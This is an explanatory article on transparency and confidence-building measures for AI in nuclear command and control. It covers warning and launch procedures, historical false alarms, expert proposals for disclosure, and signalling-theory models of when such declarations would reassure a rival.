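# Transparency and confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear forces

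## How nuclear warning and command work, and what a confidence-building measure is

Transparency and confidence-building measures for artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear forces are steps nuclear-armed states could take to inform one another about the AI they use, or decline to use, in the systems that warn of attack and carry the order to respond. They aim to keep a rival from misjudging those systems in a crisis. Experts have proposed many such measures, from exchanges of doctrine to shared safety reviews, but governments have adopted few of them. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a survey of the field for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found no framework devoted to the subject. It also found that governments had said little about it beyond that a human should stay "in the loop".

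Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, computers, links and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. The American NC3 consists of perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that Russia's system is as vast and as old as the American one, that China's is simpler and has little Cold War hardware to replace, and that India's and Pakistan's are compact and centralised. The American chain from sensor to launch is the best documented.

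### From sensor to launch

The first sign of a ballistic missile attack would be heat from the rocket plumes, which infrared satellites detect almost as soon as a large engine ignites. Ground stations process the signal and send it to three command centres: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) uses official documents and interviews with former officials to reconstruct what would happen next.

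Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM judge whether the signal is an attack and tell their commanders how confident they are. They look for evidence from two types of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and ground radar, so that a fault in one type is less likely to be mistaken for an attack. The radars reach about 3,000 miles and can detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. A president under pressure could therefore decide before the radar evidence arrives.

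If the teams are confident enough, duty officers open a conference and bring in increasingly senior officials. In a sudden, massive attack, they would probably add the president immediately. The STRATCOM commander sets out the strike options, and other advisers speak if the president asks them to. The president alone decides, without needing anyone's consent, and can choose to do nothing until the incoming warheads have landed. Most options come from the "black book", a set of prepared strike plans in a briefcase that a military aide carries wherever the president goes. Planners can draw up a new option during a crisis, but only for a small strike, because staff and lawyers still have to review it.

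To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves to the officers in the Pentagon that the caller is the president, but it doesn't unlock any weapons. The officers turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the time of launch and the codes that unlock the missiles. They can send it within about a minute. Launch crews compare the message with codes from their own safes. Missiles in silos can launch two minutes after the order reaches the crews, while submarines need about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

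### Decision time and launch on warning

According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. It also cites estimates that, allowing for the mechanical steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Ronald Reagan, quoted by Knight-Boyle, put it at six minutes in his memoirs and wondered how anyone could apply reason in that time. *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, a National Security Archive release of declassified papers, describes a false alarm in which the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a military aide in the Carter White House, to report a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. Odom later told his superior that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

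The ten minutes matter only to a president who wants to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before the incoming warheads arrive. The case for doing so is that an attack could destroy missiles in their fixed silos and cut the links between the president and the forces. However, submarines might well survive, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so a president could also wait.

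Analysts disagree about whether the United States should keep the prompt option. Its critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Its defenders, as the Congressional Research Service summarises them, reply that nobody is obliged to use it, that a president today would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. AI could strengthen either side's case. Software that sorted sensor data faster might give a leader a few more minutes to think, but it might equally persuade military planners to count on a quicker response. A rival would have trouble telling which had happened.

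A state needs more than speed from its NC3. American officials sum up the requirement as "always/never". As Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, the forces must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority. These demands conflict, because each lock or check that guards against an unauthorised launch can also delay a genuine order. The procedure for silo missiles is a compromise. Five crews of two officers share control of each squadron of fifty missiles, and two crews must turn their keys for a launch. One crew therefore cannot launch the missiles alone, but two crews could still launch them if the other three refused.

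### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Someone had accidentally let a test scenario into the live computer system at NORAD. Officers there took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive.

Early on 3 June 1980 the displays again showed an attack, this time by large numbers of submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The emergency airborne command post near Washington taxied into position for take-off, and its counterpart in the Pacific took off. By then the missiles had vanished from the Pentagon's consoles. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that three days later the computers produced almost the same information and some bomber crews started their engines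 again. Investigators traced the trouble to a 46-cent computer chip. Congress's audit office, the GAO, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in these years, and that fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities had cost more than $16 million. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the secretary of defense told President Carter to be ready for another false alert but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis.

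In the Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* recounts that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a hunch that the warning was false and reported it as such, despite protocol and the pressure to act fast, and that the system had malfunctioned. Petrov later explained that the United States would have started a war with a barrage, not five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

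People stopped all of these false alarms, but no single method would have worked every time. Petrov reasoned that five missiles were too few for a real attack. That was sound in his case, but the American screens in 1979 showed 1,400 missiles, and the same reasoning would have suggested that the attack was real. A rival would therefore want to know which independent sensors a warning system's operators consult, how long they have, and whether they are free to disbelieve the computer.

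### Automation and AI in 2026

Those were failures of automation, in which a machine does a task without a person, rather than of AI as the word is now mostly used. Automation is as old as nuclear warning. In the 1950s the American SAGE network used some of the first linked computers to connect early warning with the centres that directed interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. The United States added a chain of radars to detect ballistic missiles in 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s. The Soviet Union later built a system for retaliating with very little human action. These older programs follow fixed rules written by engineers, whereas developers train an AI model on examples, and its responses to new cases depend on what it has learned from them.

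Current American early-warning systems are semi-automated. Software detects and tracks objects, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. An engineer could write a rule-based program that used the same measurements, with cut-off values that any reviewer could read and question. Reviewers of a learned program mostly have to rely on testing, and nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to test it on. The always/never problem also applies, since a filter strict enough to remove every false track might also remove a real one.

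Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between the two kinds of software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI together as integral to nuclear systems "for decades", and separates them from "novel" AI. Under that usage, a government could truthfully say either that a radar has relied on AI since the Cold War or that the same radar contains no new AI.

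That looseness makes the most prominent official statement of 2026 hard to interpret. In March the commander of STRATCOM said that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM’s mission" and helped to analyse vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). That mission includes planning and intelligence work as well as warning and launch orders, and the commander tied the remark to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. His words could refer to analysts summarising reports with a language model, or to a learned classifier in the middle of the warning chain. The classifier would be a far more serious matter for Moscow or Beijing.

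Most of the other public evidence concerns peripheral parts of the command chain. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office functions at the Pentagon, though work continued on the cybersecurity of NC3. By September the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, had announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to identify threats. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration of the newest AI has begun, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. This is weak support, because the laboratories do research and do not run the command chain. There is even less public evidence about the other nuclear-armed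 states.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Even then, this was hard to reconcile with testimony from March 2025, in which STRATCOM's previous commander called AI "central" to modernising NC3. Shanahan is more convincing on his other main point, that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems will shape what leaders believe about a crisis, perhaps without their knowing it. A state could truthfully declare its NC3 free of AI while its leaders read assessments that analysts outside NC3 had produced with AI.

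### Confidence-building, transparency and verification

Shanahan also warns that the mere perception that a rival is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising. Confidence-building measures are meant to address such perceptions. They are steps, usually voluntary, by which states inform or contact each other to reduce misreading, without limiting their forces. Examples include hotlines and advance notice of rocket launches. In 1995, notice of a Norwegian research rocket failed to reach Russian radar crews, who took alarm at the launch. A transparency measure is a confidence-building measure that works by disclosing information. A launch notice is therefore a transparency measure, but a hotline is not, because it only opens a channel for communication. Verification means checking that a state has kept a commitment without relying on that state's word.

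Suppose Russia promises to put only one warhead on a certain missile. If it tells the United States about the missile without inviting inspectors, it has taken a transparency measure, and American officials must rely on its word. If American inspectors go to the base and count the warheads, that is verification. New START, the last treaty to cap the American and Russian arsenals, provided for such inspections. It expired in early 2026, according to the Arms Control Association.

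Software has nothing so easy to count. If a state announced that it uses no learned system in judging whether an attack is real, a rival would need access to the code and the computers that run it to check. These are among the things a nuclear-armed state guards most closely, and engineers could install a different program the day after the inspectors left. For now, a state that wants to reassure others about its AI can do little except disclose information. What could it disclose about the AI in its nuclear command, without proof, that would change how a rival interprets an alarm or an ambiguous move? Which rivals would believe it?

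## What experts have proposed that states disclose or exchange

Researchers have mostly asked specialists what nuclear-armed states could reasonably tell one another about AI in their nuclear forces, or compared what governments have already said. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, conducted one of the most detailed of these studies for the State Department's arms control bureau, and later researchers have drawn on it.

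### The 2023 study for the State Department

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) draws on roundtables, two workshops and a tabletop exercise. The team consulted senior staff from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, along with leading AI researchers, particularly those who work on AI safety. Everyone spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed, so readers cannot tell whether an idea came from an official who might carry it out or from an engineer. Chinese and Russian views were missing because, according to Wehsener and colleagues, both governments were reluctant to discuss the subject.

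In the exercise, players advised a national leader during a crisis between four fictional countries. AI took on a larger role each round, first combining data streams, then supporting decisions and finally helping to choose targets. The players trusted advice from people more than from machines, and they worried that a rival in a hurry might skip its tests. Some were willing to leave the software running during the crisis to see how well it performed. Some also proposed telling the adversary that the systems were still in research and development. But a state that had already put such systems into service would have good reason to say the same, and the adversary could not check.

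The measures proposed in these discussions fall into four groups. States could renounce or limit AI in certain systems, including NC3. Governments and companies could agree on standards for safe and responsible use. Rivals could improve their hotlines and prepare for crises involving AI. Officials, companies and researchers could teach one another about the technology and exchange doctrine.

In an appendix, Wehsener and colleagues arranged the measures on twelve scales by how much effort and international collaboration they require. The scales usually run from a public statement by an official to a multilateral agreement. On the scale for AI in nuclear command, the least demanding example is a remark by the American general Shanahan that the United States would not build an AI version of "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for automated retaliation. The most demanding is an agreement signed by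 several nuclear-armed states. The scale for safety testing runs from an American official promising internal standards to common standards backed by inspections.

These scales rank steps by how hard they would be to arrange, not by how much a rival would learn from them or whether they would work. A one-sentence statement about human control signed by all the nuclear-armed states would rank at the top of a scale, although it would reveal nothing new about any state's software. If a single government published its test methods, that would reveal far more but rank lower.

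### From a general statement to shared review findings

Ranking the proposals by how much a rival would learn changes their order. Wehsener and colleagues set no timetable for such exchanges, so the intervals in this table are only estimates of what each measure would need.

| Measure | What a state would tell | To whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | That people decide on nuclear use | Everyone | Once, with reaffirmations |
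| Published doctrine on automation | Where it uses automation and AI, and what for | Everyone | With each new nuclear policy or major upgrade |
| List of human-only functions | Which named tasks no machine will perform | Everyone, or the parties to an agreement | Once, with notice of changes |
| Exchange of testing and safety practice | How its engineers check software | Specialists from other nuclear-armed states | At regular meetings, perhaps yearly |
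| Notice of incidents | That a system has failed, and with what effect | Any rival the failure might alarm | Within minutes or hours of each incident |
| Shared review findings | Which weaknesses it found in its own systems | Selected governments | After each review |

A government gives up almost nothing by making a general statement. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in November 2026 that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, though they have made no formal commitment to renounce one. Some statements contain even less. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a parliamentary answer about AI in nuclear command, in which the British Ministry of Defence said that research to "identify, understand, and mitigate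 against risks of AI in sensitive applications" was under way. Other states can learn from this answer that Britain sees a risk, but not whether British nuclear communications contain any AI.

Su and colleagues followed up the Stockholm institute's March 2025 survey, drawing mainly on official texts and scholarly writing. They suggest, among other things, that nuclear-armed states publish their strategies for integrating AI, explaining where in the command chain they use automation and AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) contains a list that could serve as an outline. At a Washington roundtable that February, more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy sorted the possible uses into eight areas: research, monitoring (which includes early warning), advice to decision-makers, war planning,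 communications, maintenance, force management and force direction, which at its extreme would mean an automated launch authority. If a state said it used AI in missile maintenance but not in early warning, a rival would have a specific claim to assess.

A state that disclosed how it uses AI in its nuclear forces would give up some of its strategic ambiguity, the deliberate policy of leaving a rival unsure what one has or would do. Disclosing that its early-warning system uses machine learning would also show enemy hackers which software was worth deceiving. India took a smaller step in 2003, when it published the structure of its nuclear command. A political council alone can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council advises it. Pakistan learned who makes the decision, but India did not reveal any equipment.

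People use the term "AI" so loosely that two states could publish contradictory doctrines about identical software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the summary of a one-day workshop for 30 nuclear and AI policy specialists, uses the term "classic AI" for the rule-based programs that combine American warning data. The workshop's organisers recommended that nuclear powers begin with confidence-building measures and shared terminology before attempting more ambitious agreements. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar effort on cyber security terms. In 2013, the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe decided to share their national lists of terms voluntarily, with a common glossary as the long-term goal.

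A state would bind itself more tightly by listing the tasks that no machine will perform. Su and colleagues point out that governments have affirmed human control without settling which actions it covers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) proposes cooperative agreements to turn the principle into operational safeguards. One of the 2023 suggestions already specifies that a person should brief leaders on some of the outputs of AI systems. A state that issued a list would give up the option of automating those tasks later, and rivals would assume that any task left off the list was open to machines.

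States could exchange testing and safety practices. Their engineers could explain how they check a program before it enters service, how often they repeat the checks and what kinds of deception they test for. Participants in the 2023 exercise thought a rival with better tests would build more reliable systems and be less likely to start a war by accident, but might also use what it learned to improve its forces. Technical participants thought states could agree on standards openly without revealing sensitive methods. Their view is more credible because, according to Perry World House, much of the technology is commercial in origin, so the standards and testing practices are already partly public and governments could refer to those in an agreement instead of to classified programmes.

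That argument is stronger for test procedures than for test results. A state could probably reveal safely that it tests a missile classifier against heavy cloud. If it revealed that the classifier often failed in those conditions, a rival would know when to attack. The United States may also have little to exchange yet. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3, and those at the 2026 roundtable again concluded that testing lagged behind the development of new uses.

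States have to give notice of an incident quickly. A group of American and Chinese security experts, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The examples from 2023 range from an ambassador's WhatsApp message to a hotline call between the American, Russian and Chinese presidents. Su and colleagues suggest bilateral hotlines for AI-related operations, which they think could be especially relevant to India and Pakistan.

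The false alarm of June 1980 illustrates the possible drawbacks of such a notice. A prompt message to Moscow could have explained why American bomber crews were starting their engines, but it would also have revealed that American warning displays were unreliable at that moment. Soviet officers might also have taken the message for a trick.

Sharing the findings of an internal safety review would reveal the most, because the findings are a list of weaknesses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* urges every country with nuclear weapons to conduct a review that accounts for AI. Su and colleagues suggest that states that already cooperate on strategic matters could develop a common framework for assessing the risks. They compare this to past cooperation on permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming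 a weapon without a code. Sharing a framework would reveal much less than sharing findings, since each government could use the same questions and keep its answers secret.

### How far the experts agree, and what their agreement is worth

None of these groups expects a treaty soon. Wehsener and colleagues saw considerable obstacles to AI arms control. Su and colleagues consider even a dedicated forum unrealistic while relations between the nuclear powers are poor. The Federation of American Scientists favours incremental measures, and Perry World House doubts that Cold War-style treaties can work among three nuclear peers.

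The preference for starting small has some precedent. Puscas recounts that 35 states agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to give voluntary notice of major military activities. In 1986 they made such measures verifiable, and by 1990 they had added on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information. But those measures concerned troops and exercises, which inspectors can observe in person.

The studies that agree are also less independent than they look. Su and colleagues cite the 2023 study for some of their suggestions, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, funded both Federation of American Scientists events.

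Experts disagree more about who should talk to whom. Su and colleagues want to use UN bodies and international summits, where states without nuclear weapons also have a voice. Perry World House has begun a project to find measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept, while also considering the views of other nuclear powers. The Federation of American Scientists focuses more on what the United States should do within its own system. Four of its five recommendations from 2025 are steps the United States could take alone. The incident reports proposed in 2026 would pass between the government, AI developers, laboratories and military operators, and the proposal does not mention sharing them with rivals.

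Experts also differ on which uses of AI are dangerous enough to need disclosure. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists listed early warning among the low-stakes uses. A year later, participants at its roundtable warned that AI combining data from early-warning sites could raise the risk of an accident. The federation may have had rule-based software in mind in 2025, which is a good reason for any published doctrine to specify the type of AI it covers.

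Puscas, working for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, came closest to asking governments themselves, holding a closed-door workshop with states and surveying them on how acceptable and effective various measures would be. The work covered AI in international security generally, however, and states may be much more guarded about nuclear command. Puscas also gives a reason to distrust broad expressions of support. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, states with opposed aims all speak well of confidence-building measures. Some, such as Pakistan, insist that the measures supplement a binding treaty, not replace it, while others, including Russia, consider them worthwhile in themselves. A government can support confidence-building measures in general and still reject any that would require it to disclose information.

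Consultations like these are good evidence of what specialists consider feasible and of practical problems that a diplomat might miss, but weak evidence that a disclosure would reassure anyone. Wehsener and colleagues watched players react to AI in their own forces and worry about a rival's, but did not compare players who had received a disclosure from the rival with players who had not.

Expert advice also does not reliably predict what governments will do. In 2025 experts advised states to begin with shared terminology. In September 2026 the United States and China instead began with incidents, agreeing, according to the American account, to set up a communication channel for those involving "super intelligence". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, regards this as confidence-building rather than arms control because it restrains neither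 country and has no means of verification or enforcement. Depending on how the two governments interpret "super intelligence", the channel might not cover a fault in a missile-warning classifier.

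## When disclosure reassures a rival: signalling theory

A disclosure does little to reassure a rival if a dishonest government would have said the same thing. Signalling theory is a branch of game theory about how one party can convince another of something that only the first can see. Economists and political scientists developed it to study bargaining, threats and arms races, decades before anyone proposed declarations about AI.

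### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that puts the same burden on the speaker whether it is true or false. It can still carry information. For example, two friends who want to meet have no reason to lie to each other about where they will be. In the standard model, by the economists Crawford and Sobel, an informed sender advises a receiver, who then acts. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) credits them with showing that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

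A government that keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons wants rivals to believe that it does. A government that has automated the launch order wants rivals to believe the same thing, unless it hopes to deter attack by advertising the system. Since both would declare human control, the declaration alone would do little to help rivals tell them apart.

A costly signal is an act that would be harder or more costly for a state with hostile or hidden plans than for a sincere one. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways leaders can create such costs. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, typically from public anger. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although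 this also makes war more likely.

Fearon's two methods were meant for signalling threats and commitments, and they work less well for a promise about software. A government could pay for extra launch crews to show that people are in charge, but one with a hidden automated system could pay for the same crews as cover. A president could also swear before the legislature that no machine will ever send a launch order. Breaking that promise would hurt the president only if somebody found out, and a program on a classified computer might never be discovered.

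In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) doubts that states tie their hands much. Drawing mainly on the Cold War, Reiter argues that leaders keep their options open because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. That fear is a weaker reason to reject a binding promise against automated launch, because it would make such a war less likely. Military planners might still resist the promise to preserve options they have not yet thought of.

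Reassurance requires a different kind of signal from a threat. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, models two states that might both prefer to cooperate but cannot be sure of each other. One can make a concession that would hurt it if the other took advantage. Kydd finds that such a concession can build trust if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The concession must be large enough that an untrustworthy state would not copy it, but small enough that a trustworthy state would still make it.

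Kydd applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men without waiting for a treaty. Western governments could watch the tanks leave. The nearest equivalent for nuclear command might be inviting foreign officers to observe a launch exercise from inside a command post. A government with a secret automated channel would be less likely to invite them, because a visitor might notice the channel.

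### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a declaration should change a rival's mind. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has an automated launch system. It expects a state without such a system (a sincere state) to declare human control 95% of the time, and a state with one (an insincere state) to do so 80% of the time.

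Imagine 1,000 states that fit this description. Of the 300 with automated launch, 240 make the declaration. Of the 700 without it, 665 do. The rival therefore hears 905 declarations, of which 240 are false, and 240/905 is about 26.5%. In symbols, with A for automated launch and D for the declaration:

P(A | D) = P(D | A) P(A) / [P(D | A) P(A) + P(D | not A) P(not A)]

The declaration has lowered the rival's estimate by only three and a half percentage points. If insincere states declared only 20% of the time, 60 of 725 declarations would be false, and the estimate would fall to about 8%. The declaration's wording could be identical in both cases. The table adds a more suspicious rival and shows what each rival should conclude if the state stays silent.

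| Rival's starting estimate | Insincere states that would declare | Estimate after a declaration | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 26.5% | 63% |
| 30% | 20% | 8% | 87% |
| 70% | 80% | 66% | 90% |
| 70% | 20% | 33% | 97% |

Even after a fairly credible declaration, the suspicious rival still sees a one-in-three chance of automated launch. Silence is far more informative than speech in this example only because nearly all sincere states are assumed to speak. Some governments say little about any nuclear matter. If only half of sincere states and 40% of insincere ones would make the declaration, silence would raise the estimate from 30% to just 34%.

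Repeating the declaration every year would not help much either, because a state willing to lie once would usually be willing to lie again. A state gains by lying if the benefit exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the harm exposure would do to it. Precise wording raises the chance of exposure, since a spy, a defector or a leaked document can contradict a specific claim. The American and Chinese leaders affirmed human control over nuclear use in November 2024, but the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* observes that they did not define how the commitment should operate in practice. That vagueness would make it hard to catch either of them breaking it.

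### The trade-off between transparency and security

A state could make its own lies riskier by letting outsiders look. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer an explanation of why states seldom do. In their model one state may secretly build weapons while another tries to detect the work. The first state can stay closed, so that its rival has to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to inspections, overflights or regular reporting. It will not cheat secretly on an agreement if

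δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. The cost of the work is k, and δ is the weight the state gives to the future. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Better monitoring raises τ, which makes cheating less attractive.

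Monitoring can also help the inspecting state to fight. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or to build up its own forces. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

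Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. Iraq was by then mainly protecting other secrets, but the obstruction made it look guilty. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

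The trade-off is more severe when a check has to be more intrusive and when more secrets are "colocated" with the thing inspectors want to see. Coe and Vaynman contrast the production of nuclear material, which happens in a few large plants, with its assembly into bombs, which could happen at many military bases. Command software resembles the bombs because it is small and easy to copy, and it runs close to war plans, launch codes and the links to submarines. An inspector looking for a learned model would have to follow the data from the sensors to the commander's screen, and an enemy who knew that route would know where to insert false data or cut the connection.

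The model assumes that everyone learns at once when secret arming succeeds. That assumption is too optimistic for software, because an automated launch program could run for years without a rival noticing. The fear of punishment would then depend entirely on monitoring.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command and control, including that of nuclear forces. The evidence comes from East German intelligence sources. According to Green and Long, the United States kept the programme secret because the Soviet Union could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. A state that publishes the design of its command system might therefore never learn that a rival has found a flaw in it.

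Even an honest written report carries some of this risk, since a rival can infer undisclosed facts from disclosed ones. The timing of a disclosure also matters. Schelling (1980), in *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, a chapter of a book first published in 1960, recalls that hurricane winds once immobilised a large part of the American bomber force. He writes that it made a great difference whether an enemy knew in general that such things could happen or knew that one was happening now. The same is true of a warning program that is out of service for a day.

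### When states reveal and when they wait

States sometimes reveal military secrets on purpose. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that they are more likely to do so when they could replace the capability and the adversary would struggle to counter it. In the 2021 International Security podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long illustrates this with the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines. The United States guarded this ability closely in the 1960s because it gave unique warning of war and the Soviet navy could have responded quickly. A spy ring betrayed the secret anyway, and the Soviet Union moved its submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States had regained the ability, and American officials were discussing it in public, confident that the Soviet Union could not soon build quieter submarines.

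The Americans wanted to discourage a competitor rather than reassure one, but the same reasoning applies to disclosures about AI. A government could more safely admit to using a learned missile classifier if several independent sensors backed it up and an enemy would need years to exploit its faults. It would have strong reasons to hide a classifier that its commanders depended on and that a cheap decoy could fool, so rivals would learn least about the most worrying software.

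A rival would also have reason to distrust technical detail. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that stealth aircraft worked, while feeding it false information about how. A state could mix truth and deception in the same way when describing an AI system.

Another obstacle is timing. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), Canfil asks why states usually restrict technologies that somebody already has rather than future ones. A state that leads in a technology keeps it secret to stop others copying it. But when other states keep their work secret too, the leader cannot see how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Early restraint appeals only to a state that suspects its lead will be short. Canfil tests the argument on weather weapons, deep-sea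 launch systems, and data about anticipatory agreements since 1850.

Confidence-building measures restrict nothing, so a leading state gives up less by accepting them. It still gives up some secrecy, and a state that believes it is ahead in military AI may prefer to wait. An early exchange of information could correct the ignorance Canfil describes, but the leader would have to value that knowledge more than its head start.

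Perry World House cites another 2026 article by Canfil, who argues that states delay governing emerging technologies to stay flexible while they are still adopting them. It replies that people often overstate such obstacles. In its view, the speed at which armed forces can absorb AI is what matters, and this is slow enough for an agreement reached now to govern capabilities that will keep changing for years. This is a good argument against waiting for the technology to settle, but it is less persuasive to a government that is waiting because it thinks it is winning.

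### What an outsider could check

A state could disclose its intentions, its division of tasks between people and machines, the architecture of its command system, its test results or its incidents. These disclosures differ in how fully a rival could confirm them and how much they would help an attacker.

| What a state discloses | What an outsider could check | What an attacker might learn |
|---|---|---|
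| Intentions: people will always decide on nuclear use | Nothing directly; only whether later conduct fits | Almost nothing |
| Division of tasks: which jobs people do and which machines do | Some staffing, training and exercises | Which steps depend on software |
| Architecture: the sensors, computers and links in use | Large hardware such as radars and antennas, but not software | Where to strike or insert false data |
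| Test results: how often a program errs, and in what conditions | The figures, if outsiders may rerun the tests, but not whether the same program is in service | When the system is weakest |
| Incidents: that a system failed, and how | Failures that visibly affected forces, but not silent ones | Which faults to exploit, if nobody has fixed them |

The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's nuclear weapons. The table suggests this is because human control is partly an intention and partly a division of tasks, and only superficial parts of that division can be checked. A visitor could count the officers in a warning centre without learning whether they ever overrule what the screen shows.

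Incident reports look more promising. After the false alarm of June 1980, the Soviet Union could have compared an American explanation with anything its own intelligence had seen of bomber crews starting their engines. Once engineers had replaced the faulty chip, the explanation would have been of little use to an attacker. Admitting a failure is also embarrassing, which makes the admission slightly more credible than a boast. But a government could report only the incidents that others had noticed, so accurate reports would not prove that it had disclosed every incident.

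### Talking when both sides fear an accident

Schelling pointed out that a state does not always have something to gain by lying. An aggressor planning a surprise attack wants to hide the truth, but when a war might start by mistake, both sides want the truth to get through. He compared inspection systems designed to discover the guilty with those that let the innocent establish their innocence. A system could be poor at the first task and still useful for the second.

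Some disclosures about AI fit this description. Suppose engineers in one country find that learned missile classifiers mistake a certain cloud pattern for a rocket plume. If they tell their counterparts in a rival country, those engineers can test the claim on their own software without inspecting the sender's. A false report would waste some of the rival's time, but the sender would gain little and might lose a communication channel it needed later. Talk can also work between adversaries with less in common. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) finds, in a model of crisis bargaining, that cheap-talk statements by adversaries can change how states see each other's intentions.

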